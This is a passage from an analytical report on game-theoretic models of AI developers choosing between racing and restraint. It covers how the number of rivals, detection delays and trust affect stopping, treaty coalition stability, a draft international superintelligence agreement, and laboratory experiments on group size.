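The proof that nobody passes the ceiling uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other has just reached the ceiling. The firm that stopped will never move again, so by the condition above, the other firm does best to stop too.

Now suppose both firms are still active at the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees this immediately and, as the only active firm, stops too. A firm that stops therefore gets the payoff from both halting at the ceiling. A firm that continues does no better than it would against a stationary rival, because a rival that also advances takes some of its profit and prolongs the danger. Continuing against a stationary rival is already worse than stopping, so both firms stop.

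With three firms, once one stops, the other two stop for the reason just given. Fudenberg and Koh extend this argument to any number of firms and prove it in an online appendix. The firms may also stop before the ceiling, but at least one continues as far as it would have against a rival that never started, which takes 1.9 years in the market-share example.

More firms can still raise the ceiling itself. In that example, a firm's gain from pulling ahead is proportional to (n − 1)/n, as in Gan's and Polborn's models. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the ceiling only for two firms, but the same formula gives 3.9 years for three firms and 4.3 for five. The ceiling can rise further if each active firm adds its own hazard. The last active firm then faces only the danger it creates, so it may continue after the others have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that when one firm stops first, this could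 even embolden those that remain.

The result also holds only if the danger ends when development does. If the hazard λ persists at the highest level reached, a firm stops only when its own progress raises its profit no faster than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard grows and r is the discount rate. A severe but constant hazard then doesn't make any firm stop, because stopping wouldn't reduce it. A higher level of danger even prolongs the race, since firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. AI companies keep running the models they have already built, so at least part of the danger from AI could persist after development stops.

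### Late news

When a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice right away, the firm's technology stands still while the rival's keeps improving, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the rival takes long enough to notice, an endless race becomes an equilibrium, and that race is certain to end in catastrophe, but equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with firms that are past the ceiling from the start. In yearly terms, the discount rate is 10 percent, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, and the hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. An endless race can then continue only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Even if the hazard were barely above 0.5, the level at which stopping becomes worthwhile,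 the limit would be about 5 years. In this example, a delay of some months therefore does little harm if each firm knows the other is willing to stop.

With shorter delays, each firm still prefers to stop second, so both may continue past the ceiling for a while. If detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

### A rival that may never stop

Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop does more damage to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Such a firm might think the danger is imaginary or value winning more than surviving, so it need not be crazy in the ordinary sense. This report calls the other type a willing rival.

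The table uses the same example with an average detection delay of two years. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| What the firm does | If the rival is willing | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an agreed date, when a willing rival also stops | 10 | 0.74 |
| Waits for proof that the rival stopped at the agreed date | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a willing rival follows when it notices | 3.24 | 0.74 |
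| Races forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If the rival is willing to stop, stopping at the agreed date gives a payoff 4.55 higher than waiting for proof. If the rival isn't willing, the payoff is 0.44 lower. Stopping at the agreed date is therefore the better choice if the rival is at least 9 percent likely to be willing. Stopping first, without an agreed date, is better than racing forever only if that probability is at least 17 percent.

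These two limits divide trust into three ranges. Below 9 percent, neither firm stops in any equilibrium, so even two firms willing to stop race to catastrophe because each suspects the other. Between 9 and 17 percent, both firms will stop at an agreed date, but neither will stop first, and an endless race is also an equilibrium. Above 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile, so an endless race between willing firms is not certain in any equilibrium. At 50 percent trust, the probability of such a race is at most about 4 percent.

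Firms need little trust to stop here because the race is so deadly. An endless race is worth about one year of profit, and a joint stop is worth ten. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the minimum trust needed would rise from 9 to 38 percent. Firms only just past the ceiling therefore need the most trust, although stopping then would avert the most danger. Even when the odds favour stopping, a firm that stops still faces certain catastrophe if its rival never does.

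### How faster detection can make stopping harder

Better monitoring can help, but it also makes it safer for a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When news is slow, a firm that keeps racing until it sees its rival stop may spend years in danger, so it might as well stop at the agreed date. When news is faster, it can wait with little added risk, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

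Suppose each firm thinks the other is 8 percent likely to be willing to stop. If the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, both can stop at an agreed date. If it is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, neither ever stops. If it is shorter than about 7 months, restraint becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough. Even with instant detection, there is up to a 30 percent chance that two willing firms race forever.

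This reversal occurs only when trust is low, between about 7 and 12 percent in the example. Above that range, better monitoring never removes the possibility of stopping. The reversal is a poor reason to avoid monitoring, but it does support combining monitoring with other ways of building trust.

### Several rivals

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results on delay and doubt only for two firms. Extending them to more firms is an inference, but part of it is arithmetic. If each of m rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of never stopping, the chance that at least one never stops is 1 − 0.9^m. That is 10 percent with one rival, 27 percent with three, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. If the most advanced developer alone determines the danger, one rival that never stops is enough to cause the catastrophe, whatever the others do. Keeping the chance at 10 percent with five rivals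 would require each to have only about a 2 percent chance of never stopping.

The effect on willing firms is less severe. As in the three-country game, their choice depends on the chance that all of their rivals are willing. We can estimate the effect by applying the two-firm limits to this combined probability, although this is only an approximation because extra rivals also change profits. With five rivals, the 9 percent limit then requires 61 percent trust in each, and the 38 percent limit requires 82 percent. Trust of 90 percent in each is enough in both cases, so the willing firms would stop, but they would still face a 41 percent chance that at least one rival didn't. With ten rivals and the same trust in each, the combined probability drops to 35 percent. This is below the 38 percent limit, so nobody would stop in the case with the lower hazard.

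With more rivals, news of a stop also takes longer to reach all of them. If five rivals each notice the stop independently, the last takes on average 2.3 times as long to notice as a single rival would, and the danger lasts until that last rival stops too.

All of this assumes that the doubts about each company are independent. Five companies under one government might all stop when it tells them to, or all carry on. If they always behaved alike, the chance of a spoiler would stay at 10 percent however many companies there were. A common rule can therefore help without making any individual company more trustworthy, because it leaves fewer separate decisions that could go wrong.

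### Honest mistakes

A spoiler can also have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who care only about the common good, any one of whom can launch a project that affects everybody. Each estimates the project's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent determines whether the project happens. If the project is harmful and each agent independently has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

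In the main example, the harm is as large as a typical error in the estimates (one standard deviation). A single agent goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. For frontier AI, the project might be training a system beyond some level of capability. Several companies could all want to avoid a catastrophe, and the one that most underestimated the danger would still train the system.

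An honest optimist may respond to evidence, unlike a firm that will never stop. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their information, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting when many others could also act. They also suggest a majority vote, since the middle estimate is usually better than the highest. They cite a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

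Both remedies are harder to apply between countries. If each country leaves the decision to its own laws, the most permissive country decides for all of them, so the same problem arises among countries. A vote among those able to act is also biased, because it leaves out anyone who judged the project too dangerous and so never developed the ability. In AI, such a vote would exclude every company that had decided against building frontier systems.

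If a pause needs everyone's consent, one developer that honestly underestimates its benefits can block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council and treat it as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. More developers therefore make it more likely both that one will proceed while the others hold back and that one will refuse a good agreement.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right when most of their peers disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have been useful in the past because it offset a strong bias towards obedience. A further reason for caution about loss of control is that it may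 be irreversible, whereas societies recovered from most past mistakes by individuals.

### Restraint that depends on threats

Firms past the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* want to stop if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating even if the others stop, so restraint needs a threat to deter cheating. Economists have studied this most thoroughly for price cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, puts the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

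The textbook version explains why. Suppose that n firms share a monopoly profit of 1 a year. A firm that keeps to the agreed price gets 1/n every year. If its discount factor is δ, meaning that a dollar due next year is worth δ today, the whole series is worth 1/(n(1 − δ)). A firm that undercuts the others takes the entire market for a year and earns 1, but earns nothing afterwards because they respond with a permanent price war. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

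δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises with the number of firms because a cheater can still capture the whole market, while an honest member's share shrinks.

The discount factor also covers the chance that the game ends. If each year has a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough that permanently settles the contest, δ can't exceed 0.75, and a cartel of five would collapse however patient its members were. These exact numbers don't carry over to AI, because a developer that breaks an agreement does not immediately win the entire market. The formula also allows a cartel of any size if its members are patient enough. Evidence is mixed on whether real cartels form less often among many firms.

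Punishing a cheater can also hurt those who kept their word, as a price war does among firms. If AI developers punish a cheater by all racing again, they bring the shared danger back for everybody. The number of innocent developers harmed rises from one when there are two developers to nine when there are ten. Those nine have good reason to overlook a single violation, and a developer that expects them to do so has less to fear from cheating. A penalty that falls only on the cheater, such as cutting off its supply of chips, avoids this problem, but somebody has to impose it. Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states have no central authority above them and can't guarantee that they will keep their promises.

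### When racing and pacing can both last

A permanent stop is an extreme form of restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A catastrophe can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Pacing therefore means keeping that capability even with safety research, which removes the risk without ending progress.

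Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this limit, both would rather race, and no equilibrium based only on the current state of the race keeps them pacing forever. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. When the hazard is above this second, higher limit, the leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race. Between the two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

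For example, let α be 0.5 a year, β 0.3 and g one half, with a constant hazard whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium if the hazard is below 0.1 a year, and pacing is the only one above 0.25. Between those values both are equilibria, so the game resembles a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival always races ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. The same slowdown is the leader's best choice if the rival would catch up and then pace alongside it.

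Faster safety research and greater patience both widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI capability.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can build a lead in secret before anyone responds. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, their formula implies that pacing can withstand a delay between building and deployment of at most about 8 months if the hazard is 0.12 a year, and 4.6 years if it is 0.2. Pacing therefore tolerates the least delay when the danger is only just large enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation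 METR, follow their internal models, which would shorten the delay before rivals find out.

These results are again for two firms, but the formulas suggest how adding more would change them. If each additional rival's progress cuts a firm's profit further, racing together becomes less rewarding, and pacing becomes an equilibrium at a lower hazard. The upper limit stays the same because it depends only on the firm's own progress. With more developers, pacing would therefore offer larger gains over a wider range of hazards, but racing would remain just as stable.

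## Treaty models: how many must join before restraint pays

In the games so far, every developer decided how fast to go. Treaty models add an earlier decision about whether to sign an agreement. Economists built these models to study problems such as pollution and fishing, where no court can force a country to keep its word. An agreement then survives only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing.

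In the simplest of these models, only a small group stays in the treaty, and the group doesn't grow when there are more parties. But these models assume that each party's restraint does some good by itself. If a single unrestrained developer can cause the disaster, restraint by a small group achieves nothing, but an agreement among all developers becomes easier to keep.

### The smallest group that gains

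Suppose there are ten equally capable developers. A developer that restrains itself loses 3.5 in profit or standing and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. It therefore ends up 2.5 worse off, whatever the others do, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 in safety and lose 3.5.

| Developers that restrain | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
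|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

If only three developers restrain themselves, they lose by it, but if four do, they gain a little. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) uses k for the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if nobody else does, so k is 4 here. The six outsiders gain eight times as much as the members. Schelling expected members to resent that, but they are still better off than if everyone had raced.

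Whether k rises when more developers enter depends on the problem, as Schelling's examples show. If shipowners split the cost of a lighthouse, the number needed to make it worthwhile stays the same however many others use the light. In a crowded harbour, the number needed rises with the number of owners. Suppose the harbour can hold 40 ships and 100 owners have one ship each. If 90 of them agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships are in use at once, and the other ten owners' ships bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all 120 would have to agree, so adding 20 owners raises the number needed by 30.

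The ten developers are in the lighthouse case, because each one's restraint is worth 1 to everybody no matter how many developers there are. AI would be more like the harbour if the world could tolerate only a fixed amount of reckless development, for example because safety researchers can examine only a limited number of new systems in a year.

### Why the stable group is small

A coalition can break up even if its members gain from it. It is stable only if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). Both conditions assume that after someone leaves or joins, the coalition's members do what is best for them as a group.

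The group of four passes both tests. If one member leaves, the other three would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they stop. The one that left then gets 0 instead of 0.5, so it is better off staying. A fifth developer would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 as an outsider, so it stays out.

A group of five fails the first condition because a member gains by leaving. The other four still benefit from restraint, so they continue it, and the one that left gets 4 instead of 1.5. Members of any larger group also gain by leaving. A group of four is stable because it is the smallest group that benefits from restraint, and each member knows that the other three would abandon restraint if that member left.

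Even this group may never form. Each developer would rather be one of the six outsiders than one of the four members, and a first signature changes nothing by itself, so all ten may wait for somebody else to sign.

The stable group also stays at four whether there are five developers, twenty or a hundred. With N developers, the group achieves 4/N of the gain that all N could achieve together, which is 80 percent for five developers, 40 percent for ten and 20 percent for twenty. This is the main reason agreements among large numbers do poorly in treaty models. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. It reaches the same conclusion in a second model, where countries interact repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only with punishments that they would not later agree to call off.

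A guide to Barrett's work from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, covers a version in which countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each further cut costs more than the last. A country acting alone counts only its own benefit, while each of k members counts the benefit to all k, and so cuts k times as much. After cancelling whatever is the same either way, a member stays only if

k²/2 ≥ (k − 1)² + 1/2,

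which holds for groups of up to three. The total number of countries has dropped out of the formula. In the FAO's example with ten countries, a treaty among three achieves 12 percent of the possible gain. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out.

Large groups can be stable in these models, but mostly when there is little to gain. If restraint cost each of the ten developers 8.5 instead of 3.5, nine would have to join before members came out ahead. That group would be stable, but even universal restraint would be worth only 1.5 to each developer. If restraint cost only 1.5, two developers would be enough and the other eight would free ride. The total gain would then be 17, compared with 26 at a cost of 3.5. Lowering the cost of restraint can thus leave developers worse off as a group, because fewer of them are needed to make restraint worthwhile.

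Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus that stable groups are small rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. The FAO lists four such formulas, which give stable groups ranging from nobody to everybody. The temptation to free ride is a more robust finding than a stable group size of four.

### Several clubs, and players big enough to act alone

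Once four developers have committed, the other six are in the same position as all ten were before. If four of them formed a second club, they would get 4.5 each instead of 4, and members of the first club would also get 4.5. No member of either club would gain by leaving, because its own club would then collapse. A single club with the same eight members would not last, since any member could leave and get 7 while the other seven kept restraining themselves. Separate American-led and Chinese-led clubs might therefore last where a merged club would not, if each could trust the other to maintain its restraint.

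Schelling noted that a first club can also be too large. If the club had seven members, the three outsiders would be too few to gain from a club of their own. For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, on the grounds that emissions would fall even if the talks broke up into two or three competing treaties.

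The result also changes if one player controls several developers. Suppose a government can bind four of the ten and counts their gains and losses as its own. If it restrains all four, each of them gains 4 in safety, or 16 in total, and together they give up 14, so the government gains 2 even if nobody else follows. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a shared benefit whatever others contribute. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, suggests that great powers could play this role in AI.

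Protection from loss of control is a public good, because one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can be excluded from it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will supply too little of it, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. A company can, however, exclude others from a safety technique by keeping it secret. Sharing the technique may also spread dangerous capabilities, which Blomquist and colleagues count among the main difficulties of treating AI safety as a public good.

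If two governments each bind five of the ten developers, each gains by restraining its own developers whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. If five governments each bind two developers, no government gains by acting alone, and the stable group is two governments with four developers between them. The developers and the danger are the same in both cases, and only the number of separate decisions differs. This calculation leaves out any advantage one government gains from beating another, which is most of what makes the real contest hard.

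### A clause that makes every member pivotal

Almost all international environmental treaties take effect only when a minimum number of countries have ratified them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Such a clause can hold a larger group together. Suppose the ten developers write a treaty that binds nobody until seven have signed. If exactly seven sign, each gets 3.5. If one of the seven refuses, the treaty fails and that developer gets nothing, so every member is pivotal. An eighth developer would still rather stay outside, where it gets 7.

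With a threshold of ten, nobody can free ride, and each developer chooses between gaining 6.5 and gaining nothing, so in theory all ten sign. But this rule gives every party a veto. The other nine stand to gain 58.5 between them, so a holdout could demand a large payment for its signature, and all ten could try this at once. A party may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the treaty, such as an election. If each of the ten has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing for such reasons, a treaty that needs all of them takes effect only 60 percent of the time. If it needed eight, and nobody held back in order to free ride, it would take effect 99 percent of the time.

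*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that choose for themselves how many must join before a treaty takes effect. They first agree on this threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally decide how much action to take. In the model, countries settle on a threshold that requires some but not all of them to sign, and even countries that don't intend to sign often agree to it.

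In the example with ten developers, a developer that is certain to stay outside gets 4 if there is no clause and 9 if the treaty requires nine members. It would vote for requiring nine and against requiring ten, because ten would force it to choose between restraint and no treaty. A developer that doesn't know whether it will end up inside or outside expects 0.65 for each member the treaty requires, so it prefers ten. The threshold in this example therefore depends on how many developers already know they can stay out.

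*Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2013) also studies a compromise in which the parties try for unanimity first and accept partial participation if that fails. The fallback weakens each party's veto, but a party that refuses also loses less. Suppose the fallback is an agreement among seven of the ten developers. A developer sure of being outside it would get 7 by blocking the unanimous agreement, slightly more than the 6.5 it would get by signing. If all ten were equally likely to be outside, a developer would expect only 4.55 from blocking, so it would sign.

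All these clauses depend on a threat that members may not want to carry out, so a threshold is better for getting parties to sign than for keeping them in. If one of seven members leaves, the other six can still get 2.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they have good reason to waive the clause. A member that foresees this will leave and collect 6. The treaty is also unlikely to end by default, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force doesn't normally end just because its membership has fallen below the number it needed to start.

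### When one racer is enough

Suppose the danger disappears only if all ten developers restrain themselves. As before, each then gains 10 in safety and gives up 3.5. If one races, nobody gains any safety. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful developer determines the result for everyone.

The club of four now achieves nothing, and each member loses 3.5. A club of nine does no better. Schelling's k, the smallest number of members for which restraint pays, has risen to ten, so members gain only if all ten developers join. Each new developer that enters raises k further.

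Free riding disappears too, as in the three-country game. Once all ten have joined, a developer that leaves loses 6.5 and gains nothing, so the full agreement is stable without any clause, as in a stag hunt. A threshold of ten is still useful because no developer has to restrain itself until all ten have signed. Without it, a developer would need about 89 percent trust in each of the nine others if it judged them independently, compared with 35 percent if there were only one other.

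Each party has a veto here as well, but this time it would have one even if the treaty didn't require every signature, because any developer that refuses to hold back can spoil the others' restraint.

Now suppose that a developer that races while the other nine hold back also wins a prize, such as control of a market or a military lead. If the prize is worth 5 after allowing for the danger, the agreement survives, because staying in is worth 6.5. If the prize is worth 8, each member would rather leave, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. As in Polborn's model, whether the agreement survives depends on the member that values the prize most.

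A treaty can shrink this prize. If the other members quickly notice that a state has left and start racing again, that state races alone only briefly. Members can also promise to share the benefits of AI. In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, when the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable at a lower level of fear of losing control.

A prize has a different effect when each developer's restraint does some good by itself. The number that must join then rises with the number of developers, because outsiders that race ahead hurt the members. The club of four gains too little to survive much of this competition. Suppose that every outsider that pulls ahead costs each member 0.2 in lost business. With ten developers, four members would each end up 0.7 worse off, and it would take five members to come out ahead. With twenty developers it would take seven, and with forty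 it would take ten.

### Counting computing power instead of heads

Real developers differ in size. Suppose two of the ten have 30 percent of the world's AI computing power each and the other eight have 5 percent each. Suppose also that restraint makes everyone safer in proportion to the computing power it covers, so a large developer's restraint is worth 3 to each developer and a small one's 0.5. If each developer still loses 3.5 by restraining itself, the two large ones gain a net 2.5 each by restraining themselves together, and neither gains by leaving. This club covers 60 percent of the computing power with only a fifth of the developers.

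A clause that counted developers could miss this. Seven small developers would meet a threshold of seven while covering only 35 percent of the computing power, and they would just break even. If the treaty instead required 75 percent of computing power, it could not take effect without both large developers, so each would have a veto.

The result depends heavily on how much the leaders give up through restraint. If that amount also rises in proportion to size, a large developer gives up 10.5. The pair would then have a net loss of 4.5 each, and the large developers would lose slightly even if all ten joined, unless they also had more to lose from a disaster or the small developers paid them.

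In the weakest-link case, the share of computing power inside the treaty matters less than the amount outside it. A treaty that covers 95 percent of computing power fails if the other 5 percent is enough to build a system that nobody can control. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, so the amount needed to build such a system can fall.

### Penalties on outsiders

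In the original example, each developer is 2.5 better off outside a working club than inside it, whatever the club's size. A penalty of more than 2.5 on every outsider would therefore persuade all of them to join. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this approach for climate policy in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stayed out.

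The size of the penalty doesn't depend on the number of developers, which makes clubs attractive when there are many. But someone has to form the club first, and tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them. Four members with six outsiders gain only 0.5 each from their club. If penalizing one outsider lowers each member's payoff by more than about 0.08, the members would do better to disband than to punish all six. The threat is more credible once most developers have joined, because few are left to punish.

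A penalty also has to achieve more in the weakest-link case. Joining an incomplete agreement brings no safety and lowers the joiner's payoff by 3.5, so a penalty smaller than that would not persuade anyone to join before the rest. Even if a tariff brings in nine of the ten, it fails if the tenth would rather pay it and race. Members would then have to stop the tenth from building dangerous systems, for instance by cutting off its chip supply.

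### A draft treaty that starts with two powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply weakest-link reasoning to a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with anything like current methods a threat to human survival. Their November 2025 draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades.

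The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Smaller runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To make these limits enforceable, countries would have to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would otherwise make each permitted chip more dangerous every year.

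They compare their draft treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived although a few countries built the bomb anyway. But they argue that even one superintelligence, whoever built it, would be too many. They estimated that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

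Even so, Scher and colleagues sketch a path that starts with just the United States and China. The two countries first issue a joint declaration and set up hotlines, then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries start to disclose their data centres and large models in the same reporting formats. Binding limits come after the two powers have tested ways to check compliance. Scher and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical and acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

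A club of two has no value in a pure weakest-link game unless it leads to a larger one. The draft therefore gives the two powers ways to bring others in. Members may own AI chips under supervision, and their purchases and sales of chips are approved by default. Outsiders' requests for chips or chipmaking machines are denied by default. Scher and colleagues expect these benefits and the two powers' influence to persuade most countries to join, and they propose economic sanctions where that isn't enough. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage its computers, seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members must also agree not to retaliate against another member that takes such action within the rules.

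The same measures reduce what a country gains by leaving. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After that, it can be attacked on the same grounds as any other outsider. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. A government that has decided to race could ignore these duties, so they work only if the other countries are willing to enforce them.

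Not every important participant has to be a member. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make membership difficult. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty but accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement, and they propose something similar for AI.

### Who decides

The draft treaty is meant to have as many members as possible, but control rests with an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which sets policy and approves inspections. The council can act only by consensus, and each council member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Amendments the council agrees to take effect for every country in the treaty.

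Scher and colleagues limit the number of deciding parties so that the treaty can change as quickly as the technology. If each council member is independently 90 percent likely to accept a necessary change, a council of two adopts it 81 percent of the time and a council of ten only 35 percent. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change some limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

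There is also a moral case for the leaders to act first. The two countries are home to most frontier development, so they create most of the danger and have the most power to reduce it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the need for broad cooperation must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states. If AI safety is everybody's responsibility, a leading company can excuse its own inaction by pointing to everyone else's, as each of the ten developers could in the example. But a duty to act first does not give the leaders a right to decide for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues also warn against leaving global cooperation to a few decision-makers and against safety rules that hold back poorer countries.

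The Indian or French government could object that the draft asks it to give up control over its own chips and research under rules it cannot vote on, and that those rules bind the two powers less tightly than anyone else. Inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, as does finding that a country has broken the treaty, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The draft relies instead on the two powers watching each other with their own intelligence services, which few other countries could do.

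Governments that regard the arrangement as illegitimate have more reason to evade it. A country that can't buy chips may start making its own, and one that joins only under pressure may try to hide some of what it has. In a weakest-link problem, one successful evasion is enough to defeat the treaty, so resentment is more damaging than it would be under a treaty that still works with a few outsiders.

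Scher and colleagues would let the council admit new members, and they expect states with significant power or special leverage over AI to negotiate for seats. The council could also invite other countries to its debates and share sensitive information with them. Each new seat would give another government both a reason to support the treaty and a veto over changing it.

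## Laboratory experiments on group size and participation thresholds

Treaty models assume that players know their own interests and pursue them without error. Experimenters test the models' predictions by having people play the games for real money. They can also give some players one rival and others three while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with historical cases.

Larger groups usually show less restraint in these experiments. Groups of four often reach an agreement that groups of eight or twelve almost never reach. But most of the games reward partial efforts, whereas partial efforts at AI safety may bring no benefit.

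### Sellers who hold back

Some of the oldest evidence comes from artificial markets. Each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. As in a price cartel, sellers earn most as a group if they all hold back, but each can gain by producing more. (Customers, of course, would rather the sellers didn't hold back.)

Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 60 minus the total quantity on sale. Two sellers who agree to limit the total to 30 earn 450 each, compared with 400 if each chooses the quantity that maximizes its own profit. Four sellers who agree on the same limit earn 225 each instead of 144. The agreement therefore raises profits by 12.5 percent with two sellers and 56 percent with four. But a seller that cheats while the others keep to the agreement raises its own profit by a further 12.5 percent with two sellers and 56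 percent with four. Adding sellers increases both the gain from agreeing and the gain from cheating, so an experiment is needed to find out which matters more.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran markets with two to five sellers. Pairs sometimes colluded, but markets with four or five sellers never did. Four sellers might need more time to learn to trust each other, so Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no market with four sellers became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-seller markets stayed above the level predicted for sellers who each maximize their own profit.

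*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites another experiment in which sellers who could not communicate became more collusive as their number fell from six to four, and again from four to two. The evidence that three sellers collude less than two is weaker. In one experiment, pairs colluded more often than trios, but the difference was not statistically significant among the participants who were business managers.

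### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Sellers who fail to hold back lose only some profit. In 2008, Manfred Milinski, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, and his colleagues introduced a game in which the whole group faces a larger loss. Six players start with €40 each and can pay into a common account over ten rounds. If they pay in at least €120 in total, each keeps the money they have left. If they fall short, everyone risks losing all their remaining money.

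With a 90 percent risk of loss, a player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the others do the same. If nobody pays, each player can expect only €4 on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups facing this risk reached the target. One group in ten succeeded when the risk was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent, where it made sense to keep the money and take the chance.

In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) repeated the 90 percent version with groups of six and eighteen. The larger groups had to collect three times as much, so each player's fair share was still €20. In the first game, nine of the fifteen small groups reached the target, compared with five of the fifteen large ones. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

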